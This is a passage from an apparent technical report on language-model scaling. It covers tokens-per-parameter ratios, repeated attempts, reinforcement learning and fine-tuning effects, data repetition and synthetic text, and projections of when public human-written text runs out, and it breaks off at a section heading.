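The shape of the formula matters more. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the usual assumption that size and data affect the loss independently. At Meta, they trained 134 models and also used 404 runs from another team. The standard formula fitted well in the middle of each grid but erred at the edges, where models had very few or very many tokens for their size. They proposed raising the sum to a fitted power k:

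L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, the new formula is the same as the Chinchilla formula. The paper's own runs gave a k of 0.31. On three larger held-out models, at about 10²² FLOP, the new formula's average error was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula.

Their coefficients give a penalty of about 0.06 at Chinchilla's compute and 10 times the optimum, and about 0.21 at 100 times. The standard formula, fitted to the same runs, gives 0.02 and 0.07. The larger figures extrapolate almost sixtyfold beyond the held-out runs, and Videau and colleagues found k much closer to 1 on the original Chinchilla data. A forecaster should still allow for a penalty between 0.01 and 0.06 at 10 times the optimum, and between 0.04 and 0.21 at 100 times.

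### Many answers to each question

So far each user's question has had one answer. Developers can also have a model attempt a question many times and keep a correct attempt, which makes a small model more attractive because each attempt costs less. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would have a 75% chance of solving it at least once in 27 attempts. Repeated attempts help less across a whole benchmark, because the model has almost no chance on some questions and needs no second attempt on others.

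Roberts and colleagues used this measure to choose model size (N), training tokens (D) and number of attempts (k) together. They set one limit on training compute, 6ND, and another on the compute for answering, 2Nk, so a model half as large gets twice as many attempts. Their 106 models had 5 million to 901 million parameters. They took 85 from an earlier scaling study and trained the other 21 with many more tokens per parameter.

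At a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best overtrained model beat the best conventional one on all eight tasks. The answering budget allowed 27 attempts for a 37-million-parameter model but only one for a 901-million-parameter model.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
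| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

LAMBADA is the fairest comparison. If each model used the full training budget, 6ND gives about 3,100 tokens per parameter for the 37-million-parameter model and 21 for the 455-million-parameter model it was compared with. The 901-million-parameter models, used for comparison on five of the eight tasks, would have had only about 5 tokens per parameter and were also far from the optimum.

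The result also depends on being able to recognise a correct answer, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for an essay. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the forecast of extreme overtraining at 10²⁵ FLOP is a long extrapolation.

One reason for doubt is that extra compute spent on answering may favour larger models on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b as each spent more tokens on reasoning. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller one gained more. The comparison is suggestive but not a direct test, because the models reason at greater length instead of making separate attempts, and they differ in training compute.

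### Reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a model generates many tokens before it has any users. SemiAnalysis explains that in the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, the model writes several answers to each training question. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of answers per question generally rises with the compute available for sampling, though less regularly on hard problems.

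If R is the number of tokens generated in this stage, the lifetime compute becomes

N(6D + cR + 2I)

where c depends on how many of the generated tokens the model also learns from. Every term is proportional to N, so a smaller model saves on reinforcement learning just as it saves on serving users. A developer with heavy reinforcement learning could therefore want a high ratio even if it expected few users.

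Reasoning models also raise I. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that 100 times more compute for answering improves performance about as much as 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. He concludes that most future gains from this approach will require longer reasoning, and therefore more tokens per answer.

In an April 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope estimated the combined effect for leading closed models. He assumed that a developer spends about equally on pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving. He guessed that a model serves 50 million tokens a second for two months, which gives about 200 trillion tokens served and a similar number for pretraining. He also guessed that the model has 100 billion active parameters, which gives 2,000 pretraining tokens per active parameter,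 or 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Pope called this guesswork, and the factor of 100 is probably too high on his own assumptions. If the models are as sparse as Kimi K2, their optimum is 66 to 222 tokens per active parameter, and 2,000 is only 9 to 30 times that. An equal split of spending between pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving also implies a lower factor, about 22 by the cost rule. For a factor of 100, the rule implies spending about four times as much on reinforcement learning and serving together as on pretraining.

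Reinforcement learning can also lower the ratio by taking compute away from pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed compute budgets between the two stages for models of 20 million to 680 million parameters. For the smallest model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds instead that this share first rises with the budget and then falls, with pretraining always taking the largest part. Moving compute out of pretraining lowers the ratio if the model stays the same size, but raises it if developers shrink the model by a larger proportion than they cut the text.

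### Harm to fine-tuning

A lower pretraining loss is useful only if the benefit lasts through the later stages of training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the open model OLMo-1B, saved at different points in pretraining, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. Afterwards, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several standard tests. It performed about as well as a version trained on half as much text.

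They traced this to models growing more sensitive to changes in their parameters. In models of 15 million to 90 million parameters, they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, and the noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so beyond some point the extra damage outweighs the benefit of further pretraining.

For OLMo-1B, that point came at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than nearly all the large models in the 2026 record. The team saw no such harm in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so we can't tell from this test whether larger models avoid the harm or would show it at higher ratios.

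Replies since then have focused on the learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes much of the harm to gradually lowering the learning rate near the end of pretraining. This leaves the model at a sharper minimum, where small changes to the parameters alter its predictions more. The paper's best evidence comes from SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of the run. Sharpness stayed flat during that time. When the rate began to fall, sharpness and the model's loss of general ability in fine-tuning both jumped.

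That weakens the case against large token budgets, but the budget may still be part of the explanation. In their small-scale experiments, Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run and still found more sensitivity in the longer runs. Rofin and colleagues also acknowledge that they found only a correlation between the learning rate and sharpness.

Developers have several possible remedies. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning preserves more of what the model knew, but Springer and colleagues warn that it can also limit how well the model learns the new task. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used a higher peak learning rate or an optimiser that seeks flatter minima to reduce sharpness in 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens (3,200 per parameter). *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found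 that stronger weight decay in pretraining, which pulls parameters towards zero, improved results after fine-tuning.

The harm also seems too small to cancel the advantage of repeated attempts that each use little compute. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three tasks and found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat but stayed well above the Chinchilla figure. On SciQ, when they fine-tuned only on the answers, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% and the best conventional one scored 57.6%.

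### Distillation and scarce compute

Some small models perform well because developers distilled them from larger ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a finished "teacher", either text it has written or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way.

A good teacher can give the student more information per token than ordinary text does, so the developer can make the model smaller without adding as much data. The ratio of tokens to parameters still rises because the parameter count falls. But the loss formula behind ρ comes from models trained on ordinary text, so it no longer gives the right optimum for a distilled model. Busbridge and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law for distillation, which Videau and colleagues summarise. It predicts the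 student's loss from the teacher's loss, the student's size and the number of distillation tokens, and it allows for a gap in ability between teacher and student that is too wide for the student to close. A compiler should therefore mark distilled models and leave their degree of overtraining blank. The student's 6ND also omits the compute that went into the teacher.

Developers may also choose small models because they are short of compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and serving, which recently has not favoured pretraining. A company with too few chips may choose a small model to meet demand from its existing users, even if it expects no further growth.

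### What the ratio reveals about expected demand

The cost rule also gives the number of tokens a model would have to serve to justify its published ratio of tokens to parameters. For Llama 3-8B, that number is about 180 trillion if an operation costs the same in serving as in training. It falls to under 4 trillion if an operation costs 50 times as much in serving, as it would for generated text at the utilisation rates that Sardana and colleagues assumed.

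Even the wide range assumes that Meta chose the ratio to minimise its own costs. But Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version on the same 15 trillion tokens, so the smaller model's high ratio may just reflect a shared dataset. The weights are also public, so other companies and individuals pay for much of the model's use. Meta may have cared more about whether the model fits on their hardware than about how many tokens they would process.

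Correcting for sparsity also lowers the estimate of how many tokens Kimi K2 must serve to justify its training ratio. At 2 to 7 times its optimum, it would need to serve 13 to 47 trillion tokens, if the exponents for dense models apply. With the uncorrected optimum of 20 tokens per parameter, it would need to serve nearly 100 trillion.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Between the 2025 and 2026 flagships, training tokens grew by a factor of 1.6 a year while tokens per active parameter barely rose. If ρ stayed constant, the rule implies that expected use also grew at only that rate. Developers may well have expected use to grow much faster, with better hardware offsetting the effect of that growth on model size. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope explained that newer systems connect about eight times as many chips closely enough to read a model's parameters in parallel, which makes large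 models faster to run. Erdil also expects hardware progress to raise the best model size.

A rising ratio is therefore reasonable evidence that developers value cheaper tokens more than they did, provided it is measured against the right optimum and among the largest models of each family. It does not show whether those tokens are for users, for reinforcement learning or for generating training data, or how many tokens a developer expects to serve. Reported usage or revenue is a better starting point for estimating that number.

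## Projecting how much training data future models will need

Developers trained the larger open-weight models of mid-2026 on about 35 trillion tokens each. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and tokens per active parameter stay constant, a single run will need 300 trillion tokens by early 2029. A fast-rising ratio would bring the date forward to early 2028, and slower growth in compute could delay it until 2031.

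### Combining growth in compute with growth in the ratio

The number of training tokens is D = √(Cr/6), where C is training compute and r is the number of tokens per active parameter. If compute grows by a factor of g each year and r grows by a factor of h, the number of training tokens grows by a factor of √(gh) each year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, the number of training tokens grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, per year. If the ratio also grew by a factor of 3.1 per year, as Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models up to mid-2025, tokens would grow by a factor of √(5 × 3.1), or about 3.9, per year.

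The fivefold growth rate describes the largest training runs, most of them closed, while the 3.1 rate comes from open-weight models. This mismatch mattered little before mid-2025, when tokens in the open-weight table grew 3.8-fold a year and active parameters 1.25-fold, so compute grew 4.75-fold, close to the rate for the largest runs. Between the open-weight flagships of 2025 and 2026, however, tokens grew only 1.6-fold a year and active parameters 1.4-fold, so compute grew about 2.2-fold. A forecast for open-weight models alone should start from the 2.2-fold rate.

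The formula can also be solved for h, which equals the square of token growth divided by g. Cheddar's *AI gold rush for chatbot data could run out of human-written text* gives Epoch AI's 2024 estimates of annual growth as 2.5 times for text and 4 times for compute. These imply that the ratio of tokens to parameters was growing about 1.6 times a year, half the rate Epoch AI later found for open-weight models.

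### From 35 trillion tokens to 300 trillion

Growing from 35 trillion tokens to 300 trillion takes ln(300/35) / ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which tokens grow each year. The table also shows the time to reach 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion, the ends of the 90% interval that Villalobos and colleagues give for the stock.

| Case | Compute growth | Ratio growth | Token growth | Years to 100 trillion | Years to 300 trillion | Years to 1,000 trillion |
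|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio | 5 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Ratio grows at its rate before mid-2025 | 5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Ratio grows as it did between recent flagships | 5 | 1.15 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

The uncertainty in the stock affects the date about as much as the choice of case does. At a constant ratio and fivefold compute growth, the date could be anywhere from late 2027 to late 2030.

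The starting point is uncertain too. Two open-weight models from 2026 were trained on 45 trillion tokens, and starting there would shorten the constant-ratio case by about four months. Starting from closed models could shorten it much more. If Reiner Pope's guess of roughly 200 trillion pretraining tokens for the leading closed models is right, they are six months from 300 trillion.

The ratio of tokens to active parameters can't keep growing 3.1 times a year. The mid-2026 flagships have roughly 700 tokens per active parameter, and four more years of that growth would raise the ratio to about 65,000 (700 × 3.1⁴). Qwen3-0.6B has a similar ratio, but it has only 600 million parameters. The model in this projection would have 130 billion active parameters and need 8,400 trillion tokens, 28 times the estimated stock.

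It would also be a poor use of compute. Under the dense-model loss formula from *Chinchilla Scaling*, limited size would add 0.065 to such a model's loss and limited data only 0.003, so the developer would gain far more from extra parameters than from extra text.

### Reasons for compute to grow more slowly

Part of the growth in compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth would slow from a factor of 5 a year to about 3.6 (5 divided by 1.4), unless developers add chips faster.

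The supply of chips suggests a lower growth rate. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. The compute used in the largest training run can grow faster than that only if the run uses a rising share of the chips, which can't continue indefinitely. If training compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, token counts reach 300 trillion in early 2031.

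Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger data centres take longer to build. Its example is Meta's Hyperion site, then expected in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build and that Hyperion will reach the capacity of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, which weakens the argument somewhat.

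Money could be the tighter limit. In the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) calculated that the computing power of frontier training systems was growing 3.55 times a year and their cost 2.35 times. At that pace, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay without a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4 times a year. If tokens per parameter stayed constant, token counts would then grow by 18% a year.

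One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* thought growth of 1.56 times a year more likely, based on growth in chip production and efficiency, and Nesov accepted a similar figure as roughly plausible. Either rate would greatly delay a data shortage that had not yet begun. But the slowdown would start around 2029, and in the constant-ratio case the 300 trillion tokens would already be used up by then.

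Pretraining may also get a smaller share of compute as developers use more of it for reinforcement learning. If pretraining's share fell from 100% to 50% over two years while total compute grew fivefold each year, pretraining compute would grow only about 3.5-fold a year.

### How large the stock of public text is

The 300 trillion figure revises a much lower one. In *Will we run out of data?*, the first version of the study, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) treated high-quality and low-quality text separately. For the high-quality stock, they examined three well-known training datasets, in which about half the text came from the web and most of the rest from books, scientific papers, code and news. They estimated how much text exists in digitised books, public code and papers, and assumed these would make up 30% to 50% of the largest high-quality dataset anyone could build. That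 gave 9 trillion words, with an interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

For low-quality text, they combined five estimates based on sources such as web archives, popular platforms and recorded speech. The combined estimate was 741 trillion words, with an interval from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion. They said they had the least trust in the two models behind the upper end.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* projected that high-quality text would run out in 2024 and low-quality text in 2032 or 2040, depending on whether dataset sizes continued their past growth or grew in line with compute.

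Two findings from 2023 changed the estimate. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections. Filtered web text is also far more plentiful, so Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed that developers can train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised the effective stock by another factor of 2 to 5. Together, the two changes raise the original estimate of about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, close to the new central estimate of 300 trillion.

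The 300 trillion figure therefore already includes repetition. A forecaster should compare it with tokens seen, not unique tokens, and not multiply it by a number of epochs. It also covers only public text written by people, while the 35 trillion tokens of a recent model may include images and synthetic text. The comparison in the table somewhat overstates how quickly human writing is running out.

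Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by averaging two forecasts. One extended the past growth in dataset size, and the other used D = √(20C/6), the same formula as above with a ratio of 20. Their median date for a training run that uses the full stock was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. That run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

For a given compute budget, the number of training tokens grows with the square root of the tokens-per-parameter ratio, which limits how far overtraining brings the date forward. Training at five times the optimal ratio takes 2.2 times as many tokens, about a year's growth, and moves the date to 2027. Training at a hundred times the optimal ratio takes ten times as many and moves it to 2025. The team considered a factor of five reasonable, although in their simple model of a developer's revenues and costs the best factor was sometimes as high as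 100.

Villalobos and colleagues' median date of 2028 is close to the constant-ratio date of early 2029, but the two projections describe very different models. At 700 tokens per active parameter, training on 35 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, and training on 300 trillion takes about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues assumed about sixty times as much compute as the larger of these runs, and a far lower ratio. The dates agree partly by coincidence, so the agreement should not count as confirmation.

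The usable stock of text may also change. Jones (2024), in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, reported a sharp rise in the number of websites that block the crawlers AI companies use to collect text. Text from social platforms and messaging apps could add to the stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that each of these two sources holds about 1,000 trillion tokens, but using all of them would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also violate users' privacy, and rival companies control separate parts of the data.

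### Why sparse models could run short sooner

Villalobos and colleagues based their main forecast on the optimal number of tokens per parameter for dense models. Nesov instead used the optimum for mixture-of-experts models, which is higher and so requires more text for the same compute. For a model with 97% of its experts inactive for each token, he estimated an optimum of 240 tokens per active parameter, six times Meta's figure of 40 for a large dense model.

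He applied this to a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which he expected a data centre in Abilene, Texas, to be capable of in 2026. At 240 tokens per parameter, the run would need √(240 × 4 × 10²⁷ / 6) tokens, or 400 trillion. The unfiltered Common Crawl archive from before 2023 contains roughly 240 trillion. Five passes over a dataset of 40 trillion tokens, the largest any developer had disclosed, would supply half of the 400 trillion. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens at the same ratio.

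The direction of Nesov's argument is sound, but a ratio of 240 tokens per parameter is near the top of the plausible range. If the dense optimum is 20 and sparsity multiplies it by 3.3, the ratio is 66, and the 2026 run needs about 210 trillion tokens. A developer also doesn't have to train at the exact optimum, since the loss is nearly flat around it. At a fifth of Nesov's ratio, a run with the same compute would need 180 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion.

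The stock also limits how many tokens per parameter a very large run can use. Rearranging the formula gives r = 6D²/C, so a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP on no more than 300 trillion tokens would have at most 135 tokens per active parameter. It would also have at least 2.2 trillion active parameters, more than twenty times as many as Kimi K3. Such a model would be expensive to serve, so a developer would have good reason to use part of that compute for something other than pretraining.

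Several replies to *Slowdown After 2028* questioned whether repetition would help as much as Nesov hoped. One commenter noted that the 2023 experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. A dataset of 40 trillion tokens may already contain the same ideas many times in different words, so a second pass might add less. Another replied that the world contains many rare things, and some appear only a few times even in a very large dataset, so further text keeps helping by adding examples of them.

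Nesov also argued against treating all text alike. In the 2023 experiments, training twice on the better half of a dataset worked better than training once on all of it. A developer may do better by repeating good text many times than by adding unique text of low quality.

### How far repetition helps

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the study by Muennighoff and colleagues, is based on more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters. That model reached a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. The team summarised its results with a formula for effective data:

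D′ = U + UR\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and the fitted constant R\* is about 15. Four passes over the same text are worth 3.7U fresh tokens, and sixteen are worth about 10.5U. The total can never exceed 16U, however many times a developer repeats the text.

The formula can't describe repetition that does harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore counted repeated tokens at full value in the ordinary loss formula and added a separate penalty for overfitting, in which a model learns its training text too closely. In its simplest form the penalty is

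P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is fitted. Larger models and smaller datasets both make repetition more costly.

Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters as compute grows. In their main test, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula gives reached a lower loss with the same compute. It was trained on nearly twice as many tokens per parameter, counting repeats.

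Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs. They tested this by training the model each formula favoured, using 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Formula used to choose the model | Parameters | Epochs | Tokens seen per parameter | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 7.1 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 3.7 | 19.34 |
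| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.7 | 17.73 |

They traced the disagreement to the basic loss formula used in the 2023 analysis. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken that formula from DeepMind's runs, and it explained only 71% of the variation in their own single-epoch runs. Refitting it to those runs raised the figure to 99%, and the two analyses then agreed. This explanation is convincing because single-epoch runs involve no repetition.

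Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly. They trained models of each size on different amounts of fresh text, then found how much gave the same loss as a repeated run. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. With a billion unique tokens, the three extra passes of a four-epoch run were worth 81% as much as fresh text for a model with 59 million parameters, but only 59% for one with a billion parameters. Four passes over the same text were therefore worth as much as 2.8 to 3.4 passes over fresh text, somewhat less than the 2023 formula predicts.

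They also explain why earlier studies disagreed about larger models. The harm from repeating data depends on the number of extra epochs divided by unique tokens per parameter, the same quantity as in Lovelace's penalty. If the dataset stays the same size, a larger model has less unique text per parameter, so the best number of epochs is lower. In their tests, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If the dataset grows along with the model, the best number hardly changes.

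That partly answers the commenter's worry about very large datasets, because dataset size alone didn't make repetition worse in these experiments. Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that five passes over 35 trillion unique tokens would raise the loss of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model by only about 0.003 bits per byte, compared with using fresh text throughout. The team regarded differences below 0.002 as too small to measure reliably. But the formula comes from dense models with at most 361 million parameters, and nobody knows whether to use active or total parameters when applying it to a mixture of experts.

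Models trained far past the optimum also seem to tolerate more repetition. Chai and Xiong calculated that repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, at about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, or four to five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Extending the formula to 700 gives 13 epochs. If that holds for large models, repetition helps most at the ratios that open-weight developers now choose.

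Repeating data probably lowers the best ratio of tokens seen to parameters, but the size of the effect is unsettled. Chai and Xiong estimate that the best ratio is between 16 and 24 for a fixed dataset, compared with 25 for fresh text. In their fit for 500 million unique tokens, loss is lowest at 164 million parameters, 5.3 epochs and about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Lovelace and colleagues were still improving their models with nearly eight times that compute, at a ratio below 1.

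Training methods may explain some of the gap. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, it changed the recommendation from a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs to a 1-billion-parameter model trained for six, and lowered perplexity from 23.13 to 20.34. The recommended ratio rose from about 0.2 to 1.5 tokens per parameter, counting repeated tokens. Their main experiments stop at a billion parameters and 16 epochs, so neither ratio is a guide to that of a frontier model.

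Diffusion language models learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. They gained much more from repeated text than ordinary models did in a 2025 study by Ni and colleagues, cited in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Switching to them would make the public stock of text last longer, but the models in the 2026 record all predict the next token.

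These studies support the factor of 2 to 5 already included in the 300 trillion figure, but give little reason to raise it to 16. Even if better methods doubled the effective stock, the forecast date would move by only ten months with training tokens growing 2.2 times a year.

### How much synthetic text can add

Few developers disclose how much of their training text came from other models, and the known shares vary widely. The share is 0% for Llama 3.1-405B and 55% for Phi-4.

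Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the American company Arcee AI, is the clearest large example of a model trained partly on synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining it on 17 trillion tokens. The developers sampled these proportionally from a mix of 20 trillion, which included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. The synthetic share of the training text was therefore about 40%, or 6.8 trillion tokens, rather than the 47% found by dividing 8 trillion by 17 trillion. The other 10.2 trillion tokens come to 785 per active parameter, compared with 1,308 for all the text. The lower figure is better for estimating demand for human writing.

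If every developer used 40% synthetic text, 300 trillion tokens of human text would be enough for training runs of 500 trillion tokens. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant and compute grows fivefold a year, that delays the shortage by about eight months. To prevent the shortage with synthetic text, developers would have to keep raising its share. A developer now using 35 trillion tokens, 40% of them synthetic, would need 175 trillion in two years. To use no more human text than before, it would have to raise the synthetic share to 88%.

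Generating that much text is feasible. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. They describe the evidence on whether such text is good enough for training as mixed, since repeatedly training a model on its own output can make later output more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, and synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers.

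Models may be able to improve on their own training data if their answers can be checked. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggested using reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve on the first attempt problems that its base model solves only once in many attempts. The improved model could then write training text for a better base model, and the cycle could repeat. It is unclear how many times this would work, especially in subjects where checking an answer requires an experiment.

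Much synthetic text also depends on human text. More than three quarters of Trinity Large's synthetic text was web text, which developers often make by having a model rewrite existing pages. A rewritten page contains mostly the same information as the original, so it is probably worth more than a repeat of that page but less than a new one.

Synthetic text can move the best ratio in either direction. Suppose each synthetic token is worth a constant fraction q of an ordinary one. If the exponents for size and data in the loss formula are equal, the best ratio for a dense model trained only on such text is 20/q tokens per parameter. If q is 0.5, the ratio is 40, because the model needs twice as many tokens to learn the same amount. Cleaner text, with q above 1, lowers the ratio. By contrast, each further pass over repeated text is worth less than the one before, which makes adding parameters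 relatively more useful.

Generating synthetic text takes compute, which lowers the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. If the model that writes the text is as large as the one in training, a 40% synthetic share adds 13% to the compute per training token and lowers the optimum for a dense model from 20 tokens per parameter to about 14. A generator a tenth the size would barely change the optimum, and a developer can spread the generation compute over several models by training them on the same synthetic text.

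### Training larger models on the same text

A developer that has run out of useful new text can still use additional compute to train a larger model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that increasing model size with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens could give gains equivalent to up to a hundred times more compute before progress levels off.

Once the number of tokens stopped growing, the ratio would fall in inverse proportion to compute, since r = 6D²/C. In the constant-ratio case, a model reaches 300 trillion tokens in early 2029, with 430 billion active parameters and a ratio of 700. If compute kept growing fivefold a year while tokens stayed fixed, the ratio would fall to 140 after one year and 28 after two, by which time the model would have about 11 trillion active parameters.

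The first of those steps would raise the loss little, if at all, because a ratio of 140 is within the plausible range of optima for a very sparse model. Serving costs would be a bigger obstacle, so developers may prefer to use more synthetic text or spend the compute on reinforcement learning. Once text is scarce, a forecaster should estimate the available tokens first and calculate the ratio from them, instead of extending the ratio's past trend.

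## Testing scaling forecasts against later results

### The Chinchilla projections

Hoffmann and colleagues ended their 2022 analysis with a table projecting the compute and number of tokens that would make a dense model of each size compute-optimal. These are its largest rows, all for models far larger than the ones they had trained.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
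|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 trillion | 21 |
| 280 billion | 9.90 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 trillion | 21 |
| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10²⁵ | 11.0 trillion | 21 |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 21.2 trillion | 21 |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 216.2 trillion | 22 |

Several developers have since built models of these sizes. The next table gives each model's projected token count, interpolated between the rows above, first from its total parameters and then from its active ones. The first two models are dense, so their projections are the same either way.

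| Model | Actual tokens | Projected from total parameters | Actual ÷ projected | Projected from active parameters | Actual ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | 9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 1.3 | 7.2 trillion | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 15.6 trillion | 8.6 trillion | 1.8 | 8.6 trillion | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 14 trillion | 1.0 | 0.8 trillion | 19 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 22 trillion | 0.7 | 0.7 trillion | 23 |
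| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.6 | 0.7 trillion | 12 |
| Inkling | 45 trillion | 21 trillion | 2.2 | 0.9 trillion | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 34 trillion | 1.0 | 1.0 trillion | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 6.0 trillion | 5.3 | 0.3 trillion | 119 |

Counted by total parameters, seven of the eight models are within a factor of 2.2 of the 2022 projection. Much of this agreement is accidental, because the projection's rows describe dense models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have needed about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match the projection for its total size, about 34 times what DeepSeek used to train it.

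The projections are also estimates of the best split between parameters and tokens, so a developer who overtrains on purpose doesn't prove them wrong. Llama 3.1-405B is the most useful case because Meta set out to find the compute-optimal size for a dense model. At Meta's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2022 trend gives about 550 billion parameters and 11.6 trillion tokens. Meta extrapolated from its own small runs and got 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. If Meta's estimate is right, the older projection was about 30% too low on tokens, a small error for a budget 66 times Chinchilla's. But Meta's estimate is an extrapolation too, and nobody has published a set of runs at that scale that would show which was closer.

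### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

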